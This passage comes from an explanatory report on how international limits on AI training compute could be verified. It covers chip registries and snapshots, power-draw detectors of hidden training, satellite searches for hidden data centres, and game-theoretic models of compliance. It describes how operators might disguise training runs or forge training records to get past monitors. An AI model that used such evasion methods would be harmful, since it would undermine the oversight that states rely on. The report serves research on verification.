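Security features built into chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. In 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. A state trying to cheat would have far more money than a student and unlimited physical access to its own chips. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The overseer also has to trust whoever designed and made the chips, which would be difficult for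 China if they came from an American company.

Some designs go further and make chips slow down or stop unless they receive a fresh licence. This would work even in a hidden data centre, which certificates alone would not reveal. But whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's data centres. The working paper suggests requiring several parties to approve a shutdown, or letting the owner's own machines issue licences while the overseer only watches.

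### Shavit's training check

Shavit's 2023 design was an early attempt to specify how one country could check another's AI training without seeing its models. It combines a registry, chip security and inspections.

1. Each chip pauses at random moments and copies the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage. It also saves a hash of this snapshot. The developer cannot predict the moment, so it cannot swap in a harmless model just beforehand.
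2. The developer keeps a training record. This contains the settings, the data in the order the model processed them, and complete copies of the model from various stages of training. It gives the verifier hashes of the record.
3. The verifier picks chips at random from the registry. Inspectors confirm the serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the snapshot hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to identify the training record that accounts for the snapshot.
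5. The verifier picks short stretches of the recorded training and recomputes them on secure machines, starting from one saved copy of the model. The result should be close to the next saved copy. An exact match is unlikely because of small hardware variations.
6. If the record is genuine, the verifier uses it to check the rule, for example by adding up the training compute or testing the finished model.

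Recomputing samples avoids repeating the whole run. Step 5 is the weak point, because a developer might construct a false record that passes the test. The developer knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on training. Shavit found no proven defence and left the problem open.

To make forgery harder, he suggested that developers submit a hash of their data and settings before training starts, when they do not yet know what the snapshots will contain. He also suggested requiring them to start every model from random numbers that the verifier can reproduce, so that they could not report one long run as several short ones. Submitting the hash in advance works badly for reinforcement learning, which generates much of its data during training.

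The design has two other gaps. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit would exempt some chips until someone finds a reliable way to distinguish such work from AI training.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors could sample chips as the IAEA samples containers. If an owner misuses 1% of its chips and they check 300 at random, their chance of finding at least one misused chip is:

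1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This result assumes that the registry is complete, that the owner cannot predict which chips will be inspected or swap them, that every misused chip still carries evidence of the misuse, and that inspectors always recognise it. Relaxing these assumptions changes the result considerably.

| Chips misused | Chance that a check recognises misuse | Chance that 300 checks find any | Checks needed for 95% |
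|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% | 2,995 |

The total number of chips hardly affects these figures if it is much larger than the sample, but it determines how serious misuse of a given percentage would be. One per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster is 1,000 chips, which would take about eight years to complete the 10^26 FLOP run. One per cent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents could complete it in two weeks. An overseer that treated the world's chips as a single population would therefore have to look for misuse of much less than 1% of them.

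Shavit's formula also allows for chips that took part in a run without recording a snapshot. If chips take f snapshots a day on average and the run uses them for d days, the chance that a randomly chosen chip carries evidence is:

share of chips in the run × (1 − e^(−f × d))

He assumes that each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, so f is 0.1. After 30 days, 95% of the chips in a run would have recorded at least one. Colossus 2 would need only two days for the 10^26 FLOP run, and by then only about 18% would have. But if all its chips took part, checking 12 chips at random would have about a 90% chance of finding evidence. A very fast run remains easy to detect because it needs so many chips, though inspectors might detect it only after it had finished.

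Global monitoring takes more work. Shavit imagined a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Together they would have about 1.5 times the computing power that existed in March 2026. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

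The workload is inversely proportional to the limit. At Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors. An overseer that wanted to catch a run before it reached the limit would need even more, because it would have to detect a smaller amount of training.

### Keeping secrets during a check

Hashes can keep a model or data secret at first, but eventually some machine has to process the real thing. The usual proposal is to do this on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides guard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a version in which the overseer provides and operates the chips, so that the owner cannot fake the result. The owner controls the cables and searches people as they leave, so that only the agreed answer gets out. The owner may also need to enclose the room in metal to block radio signals.

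A pass-or-fail answer contains one bit of information, so a thousand answers come to 125 bytes. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, so the overseer could not steal one this way. It could still learn something short and valuable, such as whether a military site trains models on weapons data. Owners would therefore want to approve the questions as well as limit the length of the answers.

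An overseer also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a solution that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tried in 2026, when it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with safety prompts that nobody had used before. Google and the institute both approved the code, and the encrypted prompts and the model's parameters then went into a secure enclave (a protected computing environment) on Google's side. Only the institute could decrypt and grade the answers.

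Google was a willing partner, and the model was a small one from an older generation. Rival governments would be much more suspicious of a protected area inside each other's hardware. The Institute for Progress also describes a possible AI inspector that reads sensitive files, reports only whether it found a breach and then has its memory wiped. Both governments would have to trust the same AI system, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

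### How the designs fit together

Early surveys mostly collected methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focused on detecting unauthorised development and left forbidden uses of AI for later work. Scher and Thiergart's survey covers three example policy goals and, by Koopmanschap and Barten's count, up to a hundred measures.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* turned the list into a structure. An overseer has to answer four questions:

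- Did the developer produce its declared models and outputs in the way it said?
- Do they comply with the rules?
- Are declared data centres doing undeclared work?
- Are there undeclared data centres?

The working paper proposes six layers of verification: chip security features, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Once fully developed, each layer should be enough on its own to answer all four questions.

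Extra layers of monitoring help only if they can detect the method a cheat uses. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent layers each have a 60% chance of detecting undeclared work at a declared site. All three would miss it only about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if the overseer has only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared site, a cheat will build one, and the chance of catching the cheat will be 30%. The layers may also be less independent than they look, since one corrupt supplier could compromise both the chips and the sensors.

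Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, published in November 2025, adds a plan for enforcing its thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Members of a coalition led by the United States and China would move all but their smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Tracking chips cannot reveal a new idea for an algorithm, so the agreement includes measures such as monitoring where AI researchers work, which would intrude on individuals' lives far more than a registry of machines.

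Three of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would also ban training above a fixed amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, set it at 10^27. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A forbidden run spread over a year would therefore need about 79,000 H100s to break the 10^27 limit but only 79 to break the 10^24 limit. How hard the overseer's job is depends at least as much on the limit as on the monitoring technology.

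The Institute for Progress wants the United States to develop monitoring tools now, in case it later needs to agree with other countries on limits to using AI to automate AI research. It does not propose a treaty. By its account, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side. It recommends a consortium of government and industry, shared hardware for experiments and a pilot data centre where outsiders can verify the work. It also proposes a competition, which would be a harder test of the tools than a demonstration by their inventors. Teams would run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated.

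### What three commitments would require

An agreement might require developers to report large training runs, test models before release, or keep training below a cap. These commitments need very different amounts of monitoring.

| Commitment | What the overseer must establish | Main methods | Most sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report large runs | That reports are accurate and no large run is missing | Registry, declarations, power sensors, searches for undeclared sites | When and how heavily each site trains |
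| Test before release | That the released model is the one that passed | Secure enclave or trusted cluster, hashes of the model | The model's parameters and the test questions |
| Cap training | That nobody has exceeded the limit anywhere | All of the above, plus records of what chips computed | Training methods, data and military uses |

Reporting could start with existing business records. A developer can state a training run's dates, number of chips and total FLOP without handing over its model. Checking an honest report is fairly easy, but finding an unreported run requires accounts for every large site and a search for hidden sites. Missing a few runs would matter less under a reporting rule than under a cap, because the runs themselves would be legal and the overseer would lose only information.

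Testing before release requires closer access to fewer models. If the rule covers only public products, the overseer does not have to search for secret data centres, because it can find the products on the market. It still has to confirm that the company has not replaced the tested model with another. A hash of the parameters could show this if trusted hardware calculated it. The rule would not cover secret uses or accidents during development, such as the intrusion into the Australian health portal.

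A cap is the hardest to verify because the overseer must show that something did not happen. It must find undeclared sites, account for the chips at declared ones and distinguish forbidden training from permitted work. It must also monitor further training of existing models, including open-weight ones, because this can make them more capable with much less compute. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for such training. A cluster of 16 H100s, which their agreement would leave unmonitored, could reach that limit in about six months.

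## Tests and estimates of whether monitoring would work

In 2026 researchers showed that they could tell AI training from other work by measuring a chip's power use, but they tested at most eight chips at a time. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a frontier-scale cluster. By rougher estimates, overseers could probably find most undeclared sites with 10,000 or more chips if nobody was hiding them, but would struggle to find one with 1,000.

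Most of the experimental evidence is new. In July 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* listed four specific proposals for verifying rules on large-scale AI and described only one, for checking training records, as experimentally demonstrated.

### Telling training from inference

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors built into Nvidia chips to record nine readings every second, such as power, temperature and memory use, without looking at the model or its data. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, with up to eight chips running together, and included training models of up to 70 billion parameters.

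A classifier that learned from these recordings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on runs excluded from its training data. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. It also scored above 99% on undisguised work from a type of chip absent from that data. Training stands out partly because it takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and so uses more energy.

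The researchers then disguised training as other work. The classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the hardest disguises that were new to it. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training run across several chips, which is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips.

These results depend on the readings being genuine. A data centre's owner controls the software that reports them, so an overseer would need chips with tamper-resistant sensors and signed readings. Such chips do not exist yet.

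A probe outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. After they retrained it and added a rule, it detected at least 98% of the training they tried to disguise. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

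Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a monitor only to recordings of the work an operator had declared, so that it would raise an alarm at anything unlike them. The data were 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a 168-million-parameter model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

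The chip was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours and ran declared inference for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, but such a short test cannot rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour. Even at the idle rate of one alarm every 8.35 hours, 100,000 idle chips would send the overseer about 12,000 alarms an hour, so it would have to combine readings from many chips before reacting.

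The monitor also depended on good recordings of the declared work. In one check, using recordings from a single day led it to falsely flag 29% of the same kind of work on other days. When the recordings left out one kind of permitted work, the monitor's alarm was on almost constantly during that work, which an inspector would at least notice. Other faults left it silent during hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly run some known training to check that the monitor still reacts.

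It is unclear how well a detector works outside the laboratory that built it. Kimpson tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector on the new recordings. One wrongly classified as training every recording of a chip processing users' prompts, which is part of inference. The other made this error on only 2.4% of those recordings but completely missed one form of hidden training. Differences in recording equipment may explain some of these errors. Rahman and Tajdari's better results on unfamiliar chips suggest that a detector should be trained on data from a wide variety of hardware.

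| Test | Hardware | Largest model trained | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip types, up to eight chips together | 70 billion parameters | 98.9% of training | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 21 billion parameters | 97% accuracy across three kinds of work | Counted within the 97% |
| Kimpson | One H200 | 168 million parameters | All 188 hidden episodes | One in 8.8 hours, mostly idle |

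A frontier developer may train a model with a trillion parameters on 100,000 chips. Kimpson's model was about 6,000 times smaller, and the largest cluster in any of these tests had eight chips.

### Measuring a whole data centre's power

One meter on a building's power supply would be much simpler to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether such a meter could detect training. When many chips train one model, they repeatedly calculate and then pause together to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

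The detector divides five minutes of power readings into short overlapping frames and looks for a rhythm that persists from frame to frame, even if it gradually speeds up or slows down. In the simulation it caught at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods. A simpler method that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98% when the rhythm was perfectly steady but only 59% when it drifted slightly. The meter would not have to be very sophisticated. It would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

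The team also simulated operators who tried to hide their training. Over a full day of monitoring, the detector caught at least 87% of runs, even with the best disguise tested. In a small test with real training, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

This simulation is weaker evidence than a measurement. The simulated training follows published measurements of real data centres, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. They plan a test on real chip clusters but do not yet have the equipment. They also list lawful activities that could set off the detector, such as bulk evaluation of a finished model or permitted training below a threshold.

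Power readings say much less about how much computing a site does. The relationship is:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

An overseer can measure total electricity use, but the same amount of electricity can support very different amounts of computation because the energy per operation varies with the data and the number format. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this variation on Nvidia A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because some formats run faster than others. If the overseer could also rerun the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

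At a large site, even 5.9% is a lot of computation. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days at top speed, and 5.9% of that is 1.5 × 10^25. If the A100 result carried over, power measurements could miss a training run that was above the EU's threshold and 15 times Scher and colleagues' upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. Meters therefore seem more useful for detecting training than for enforcing a strict limit on its size.

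### Why most alarms could be false

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If 5 of 1,000 monitored sites are breaking the rules, a test that catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 5% of the other sites would flag four or five violators and about 50 compliant sites.

violators flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

other sites flagged: 995 × 0.05 ≈ 50

share of flagged sites that are violators: 4.5 ÷ 54.25 ≈ 8%

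An overseer that accused every flagged site would be wrong about 11 times out of 12, so it needs a second test. If that test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 4 violators and 2.5 innocent sites fail both, so 62% of the remaining suspects are violators. A third such test raises the share to 97%, but by then the overseer has cleared more than a quarter of the violators.

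The errors would often not be independent. A site with unusual but lawful work might fail every test based on power for the same reason. A different kind of check, such as rerunning the work on a trusted machine, questioning staff or visiting the site, would be more informative than another power test. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself show that anyone broke an agreement. In Kimpson's test, undeclared non-AI work also kept the monitor in alarm nearly all the time, which was correct because it was designed to detect anything undeclared.

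A test that runs continuously has many more chances to raise a false alarm. A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period means nearly three false alarms per site per day, or about 285 a day at the 99 sites that Epoch AI was tracking. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the number by combining evidence from successive periods and raising an alarm at any point in the day when the total is strong enough. In their simulation, 3 of 2,000 innocent sites set off an alarm within a day. If an overseer restarted that test daily at the 99 sites, it would get about one false alarm a week, which a small team of inspectors could investigate.

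### Checking training records

Shavit points out that repeating a whole training run to check a developer's records would take as much computing as the original, and the developer would have to reveal its data and model. Repeating a one per cent sample of the 10^26 FLOP run would occupy only 1,000 H100s for 29 days.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tested ways to expose a false training record using less computation. One uses the fact that a model temporarily performs especially well on data it has just been trained on. If the record lists a text as training data from shortly before the developer saved a copy of the model, that copy should predict the text unusually well. In experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of false records, including every kind of forgery known from earlier research on proving who trained a model. Someone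 might still devise a better forgery, so Shavit's problem of a convincing false record remains open.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partial reruns can verify practically every property of a training run, including its data and the model's structure. However, the operator must give the complete record to a data centre that both sides trust. The trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a step towards this, but it examined how a finished model answered questions, not how Google had trained it.

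### Confirming where a chip is

Timing replies over the internet is a well-established way to estimate a computer's location. *GeoFINDR* (2025) describes a program that checks where rented cloud machines are. It starts from the location the provider declares and measures delays using a public network of machines whose positions are known. The rented machines were ordinary ones whose owners had not hidden them, so they were easier to locate than a smuggled AI chip would be.

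*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers location checks over a network insufficient on their own but useful alongside other evidence. Satellite signals are another option, but data-centre owners would probably have to install antennas, and the overseer would have to pay for access to the satellites. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores how to recognise individual chips, which could help show that the right chip responded to a location check.

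Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software that would use reply times to indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia strongly opposes compulsory controls, and its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that built-in kill switches and back doors would give hackers a way in. That is a serious objection to chips that outsiders can switch off, but it applies less to software that only answers a location request. Voluntary software would mainly help honest customers prove where their chips are, because smugglers would not install it.

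American law may soon require location checks on exported chips. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and the bill would require whatever technique is feasible when it becomes law. The paper also says that manufacturers could add reply-time checks through a firmware update. If so, an overseer could also check many chips that customers already own.

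### Finding undeclared sites

An overseer's chance of finding a hidden site depends mostly on the site's size. Koopmanschap and Barten base their cut-off of 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, on an experiment by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

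Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 chips fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have cooling towers, so a small building with them looks unusual from above. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive outside.

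The table combines these estimates with the speeds from the earlier example.

| H100s at one site | Approximate power | Chance of finding it if nobody is hiding it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | High | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Fairly high, mainly from satellite images | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Low, because it resembles ordinary buildings | 29 days | 8 years |
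| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Very low from outside | 9.5 months | 79 years |

Satellite searches suit a limit on training compute near today's frontier. They would do little to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 1,000 chips could exceed in a month. They can also miss training that is spread over several sites or done on small clusters, because they target single large buildings.

Small sites are also hard to identify from electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a search covered the larger group and wrongly flagged 5% of them, inspectors would have to visit 500 to 1,500 data centres needlessly, not counting smelters and other industrial sites with steady power use.

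These estimates apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Chip accounting sets only a loose upper limit, because about a million H100-equivalents may stay untraced and a hidden cluster could in principle contain all of them. Many of those chips probably belong to small companies that nobody has counted, so the total is a poor estimate of how much computing power is actually hidden.

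Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how long a search would take. For informants, a simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of people who know. Suppose each person at a secret site has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others:

chance of a report within t years = 1 − 0.99^(people × t)

If each person involved in a secret project has a 1% chance per year of informing on it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 people informs is 63% within a year but 8% during a 29-day training run. With 20 people, it is 18% within a year. The 1% is an assumption, and loyalty or fear could make the true figure much lower. But building a large site takes far longer than 29 days, which would give informants and satellites more time to expose it.

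Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the limit on compute falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before other parts of a monitoring system do. Inspectors can check known chips one by one, whatever the limit, and can track new ones from a handful of factories. If they could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden sites mainly at the start of an agreement, to find chips companies had already bought.

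### Time, cost and the case for investing first

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates how long several monitoring methods would take to prepare. Informants and other human sources would take less than a year, checks of chips' locations based on how quickly they reply would take two to four years, and chips that log snapshots of a model would take one to five years. These are expert judgements from November 2024, so the longest estimate runs to late 2029. A government that started late or spent little could easily miss these dates.

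The built-in sensors that Rahman and Tajdari read do not noticeably slow a chip, whereas a more detailed monitoring method they cite adds 1,200–5,300% to a program's running time. Because Gargiulo and Kulp expect probes on cables to need regular access to the building and probably continuous monitoring on site, the staff could well cost more than the probes.

In September 2026 The Economist argued that limits on training extremely powerful AI could be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru, which cited the RIA Novosti agency. The Economist also covered a proposal to sell chips with built-in monitoring, which might drive some countries to make chips in secret. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, thought monitoring was possible only with substantial investment and more research.

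Worry about secret chipmaking seems premature. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden factory could not produce frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They expect secret chipmaking to become a problem only if much simpler chips are enough for dangerous AI, and by then hidden data centres would already be harder to find than hidden factories. The comparison with nuclear weapons is more convincing for low training limits than for high ones, because a limit near the frontier concerns sites that satellites can usually find.

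The Future Society's caution fits the experiments, which have so far involved only a few chips and simulations. But governments could impose a crude restriction without better technology, because inspectors can already confirm that a known site is switched off. Research is needed for an agreement that lets data centres keep running while inspectors check what they do. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such an agreement to attract more political support, because permitted work could continue.

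## Whether states would agree, and who would oversee

A state keeps an agreement if it expects to lose more from cheating than it gains. Monitoring can deter cheating even if detection isn't nearly certain, but monitors have to discover a violation while other states can still respond. A pact between the United States and China could cover most AI compute, while a UN treaty would give more countries a say. No proposal has a dependable way to stop a developer whose government refuses to join.

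### The compliance condition

Take a state that gets 0 if it complies. If it cheats, it gains g if nobody notices and loses L if others catch it, which happens with probability p. It complies if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

pL > (1 − p)g

Solving for p gives:

p > g ÷ (g + L)

If a state thinks cheating is worth 10 (g) and the penalty is 30 (L), the probability of detection (p) has to exceed 0.25, so an overseer that missed 70% of violations would still deter cheating. But p has to exceed 0.77 if the state thinks cheating is worth 100, or if g stays at 10 and the penalty shrinks to 3.

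The size of g depends on what a government believes about AI. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent military dominance has a very large g, while one that expects to lose control of it has a negative g and would refrain even without inspectors. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that no state has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower all governments. If every government believed this, few would want to cheat, but governments would still want inspectors because none could be sure what its rivals believed.

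L may be small for a great power. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on training compute agreed by China and the members of NATO. Finke assumes that material penalties would hardly restrain the great powers, so their main reason to comply would be to avoid damage to their reputations.

The relevant p is also lower than the detection rates in laboratory tests, because other states have to believe a finding and act on it. If monitors have a 60% chance of finding a violation and other states then have a 40% chance of responding, p is 0.24, slightly too low for the first example. Monitors would need that 60% chance even in the weakest part of the monitoring system, because a cheat is likely to exploit that part, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

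### Detection before the lead is decisive

A cheating state already has what it wanted if monitors find the violation too late. If monitors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project, their chance of discovering it within t months is 1 − 0.9^t, or 19% after two months and 27% after three. With g = 10 and L = 30, monitoring deters cheating only if the project needs nearly three months or more to gain a decisive lead, or nearly four if other states take a month to respond.

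Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, develops this idea into a game between two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI, one of them about six months ahead. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time, so p, the chance of timely detection, must exceed 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%, to deter cheating. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and did not estimate them.

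When the pause starts, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, twice its original lag, because it progresses largely by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so after one year the follower would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Monitors then have less time to reach the 32% and have to search harder, and eventually the burden of searching outweighs what either country gains from the agreement.

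| Version of Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (by then the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The other country needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
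| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

A pause on training that does not restrict chipmaking therefore gets harder to maintain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their draft. Because it lets existing chips keep running, a country that openly broke it might move quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the looser version partly to keep today's AI services available.

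In Gan's model, countries respond to a violation by restarting their own programmes, but this threat can be hard to believe. The main example assumes that a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan used 80%, the figure from the scenario behind the model, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after catching the follower in a violation, because joining the race would only add to the danger. No amount of monitoring could then deter the follower until about six months into the pause, when safety research had made a race less dangerous. At 28%, the threat was credible, but the agreement was worth so little that it lapsed almost at once. A pause that relies on this threat therefore needs governments to fear a race enough to value the agreement, but not so much that they would refuse to join one.

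In the model, being overtaken also counts as a defeat in itself, which is questionable. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the highest level of capability first. If only reaching that level first matters, the follower gains little by cheating.

Faster monitoring would help under any of these assumptions. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), if states could verify compliance almost in real time, a violator might have only hours to complete a decisive move.

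### Advantage and secrets

American companies lead in AI, so the United States would give up the most under limits. Scher and colleagues list the loss of this lead among the drawbacks of their plan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concedes that cooperation may be unnecessary if export controls and very strong security around models keep the United States ahead. This is a serious alternative for someone worried mainly about China, but it does not address accidents at American laboratories, and Finke puts the lead over China at only about seven months.

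A mutual pause could let the leading country keep its lead, but the follower may then object, as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan. In Gan's main example, a race would leave the two countries with equal control. If the leader would instead get 55% of the control, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement can last only until month 10.8. At 60%, it can last only until month 2.9.

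Inspectors may also learn secrets, even when everyone complies. Gan leaves out this harm and counts only the resources spent on monitoring, which at the start take 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains. A government that valued its exposed secrets at more than the remaining 0.64 would refuse to join. Managed access and trusted clusters could reduce the exposure, and an agreement could start with commitments that reveal less, such as reporting large training runs. These measures answer the concern fairly well for commercial data centres, but less well for military ones, where even the amount of computing is sensitive.

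### Entrenched companies and a powerful overseer

Some political and technology leaders suspect that the largest AI companies want rules that protect their dominance, according to Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise lists capture by industry among the risks for an international AI agency.

Compute thresholds spare small developers the cost of reporting and testing, but they would not protect newcomers from the effects of a cap on training. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took roughly four to five times the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow. Under that cap, a newcomer could not train a model on that scale, while companies that already owned larger ones could keep selling them. A treaty with such a cap would need to address their advantage, for instance by regulating prices or access.

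An overseer could abuse its own power too. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers. They reply that the current path is worse, because control of a superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people. As safeguards, they suggest narrow powers, control by several states, and transparency. Their comparison assumes that someone will build superintelligence and be able to control it. Readers who doubt this will compare the overseer with today's companies instead, and will find tracking researchers much harder to justify. The danger also depends on the overseer's design, since an authority that can switch off chips has far more power to abuse than inspectors who read serial numbers.

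Most countries have no frontier developer and would live under rules that others had negotiated. The Mail & Guardian article argues that African and other developing countries may suffer a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. It calls for them to have a formal voice, along with money and training for their regulators. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of only the United States and China, because a smaller council could change the rules faster. Other countries would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A cap would have little effect on most of them at first, since they train no models near it, but it would stop them from catching up.

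### Concentrated power and the case for dispersal

The concentration of AI in a few companies and two countries makes inspection easier, and it would be a reason for oversight even if no developer ever broke a rule. These companies and their governments can decide who gets advanced AI and on what terms, as Europeans learned when Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, adds that governments risk depending on these companies for the evidence they need to regulate them.

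Oversight would give other states information and perhaps some influence over testing, but the companies would keep their chips. People who think the concentration itself is the danger may therefore prefer more open-weight models, more developers and data centres in more countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* takes this side, arguing that restrictions on access to models may undermine the safety they are meant to protect. Nobody can cut a country off from a model it has already downloaded, and independent researchers can examine the model without asking permission.

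Nobody can recall a published model, and Scher and colleagues expect the spread of AI hardware to make tracking harder. Whether to favour dispersal depends largely on which harm seems worse. Dispersal protects against a dominant company or government that abuses its position, but not against a small group that uses AI to design a pathogen, and it may help such a group.

Komaitis proposes dispersing expertise instead of chips. Researchers in Nairobi might notice risks that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss, such as those involving a local language. Expertise is the easiest thing to disperse without complicating oversight, because a new testing institute does not add a data centre for inspectors to visit.

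### Deterrence by sabotage

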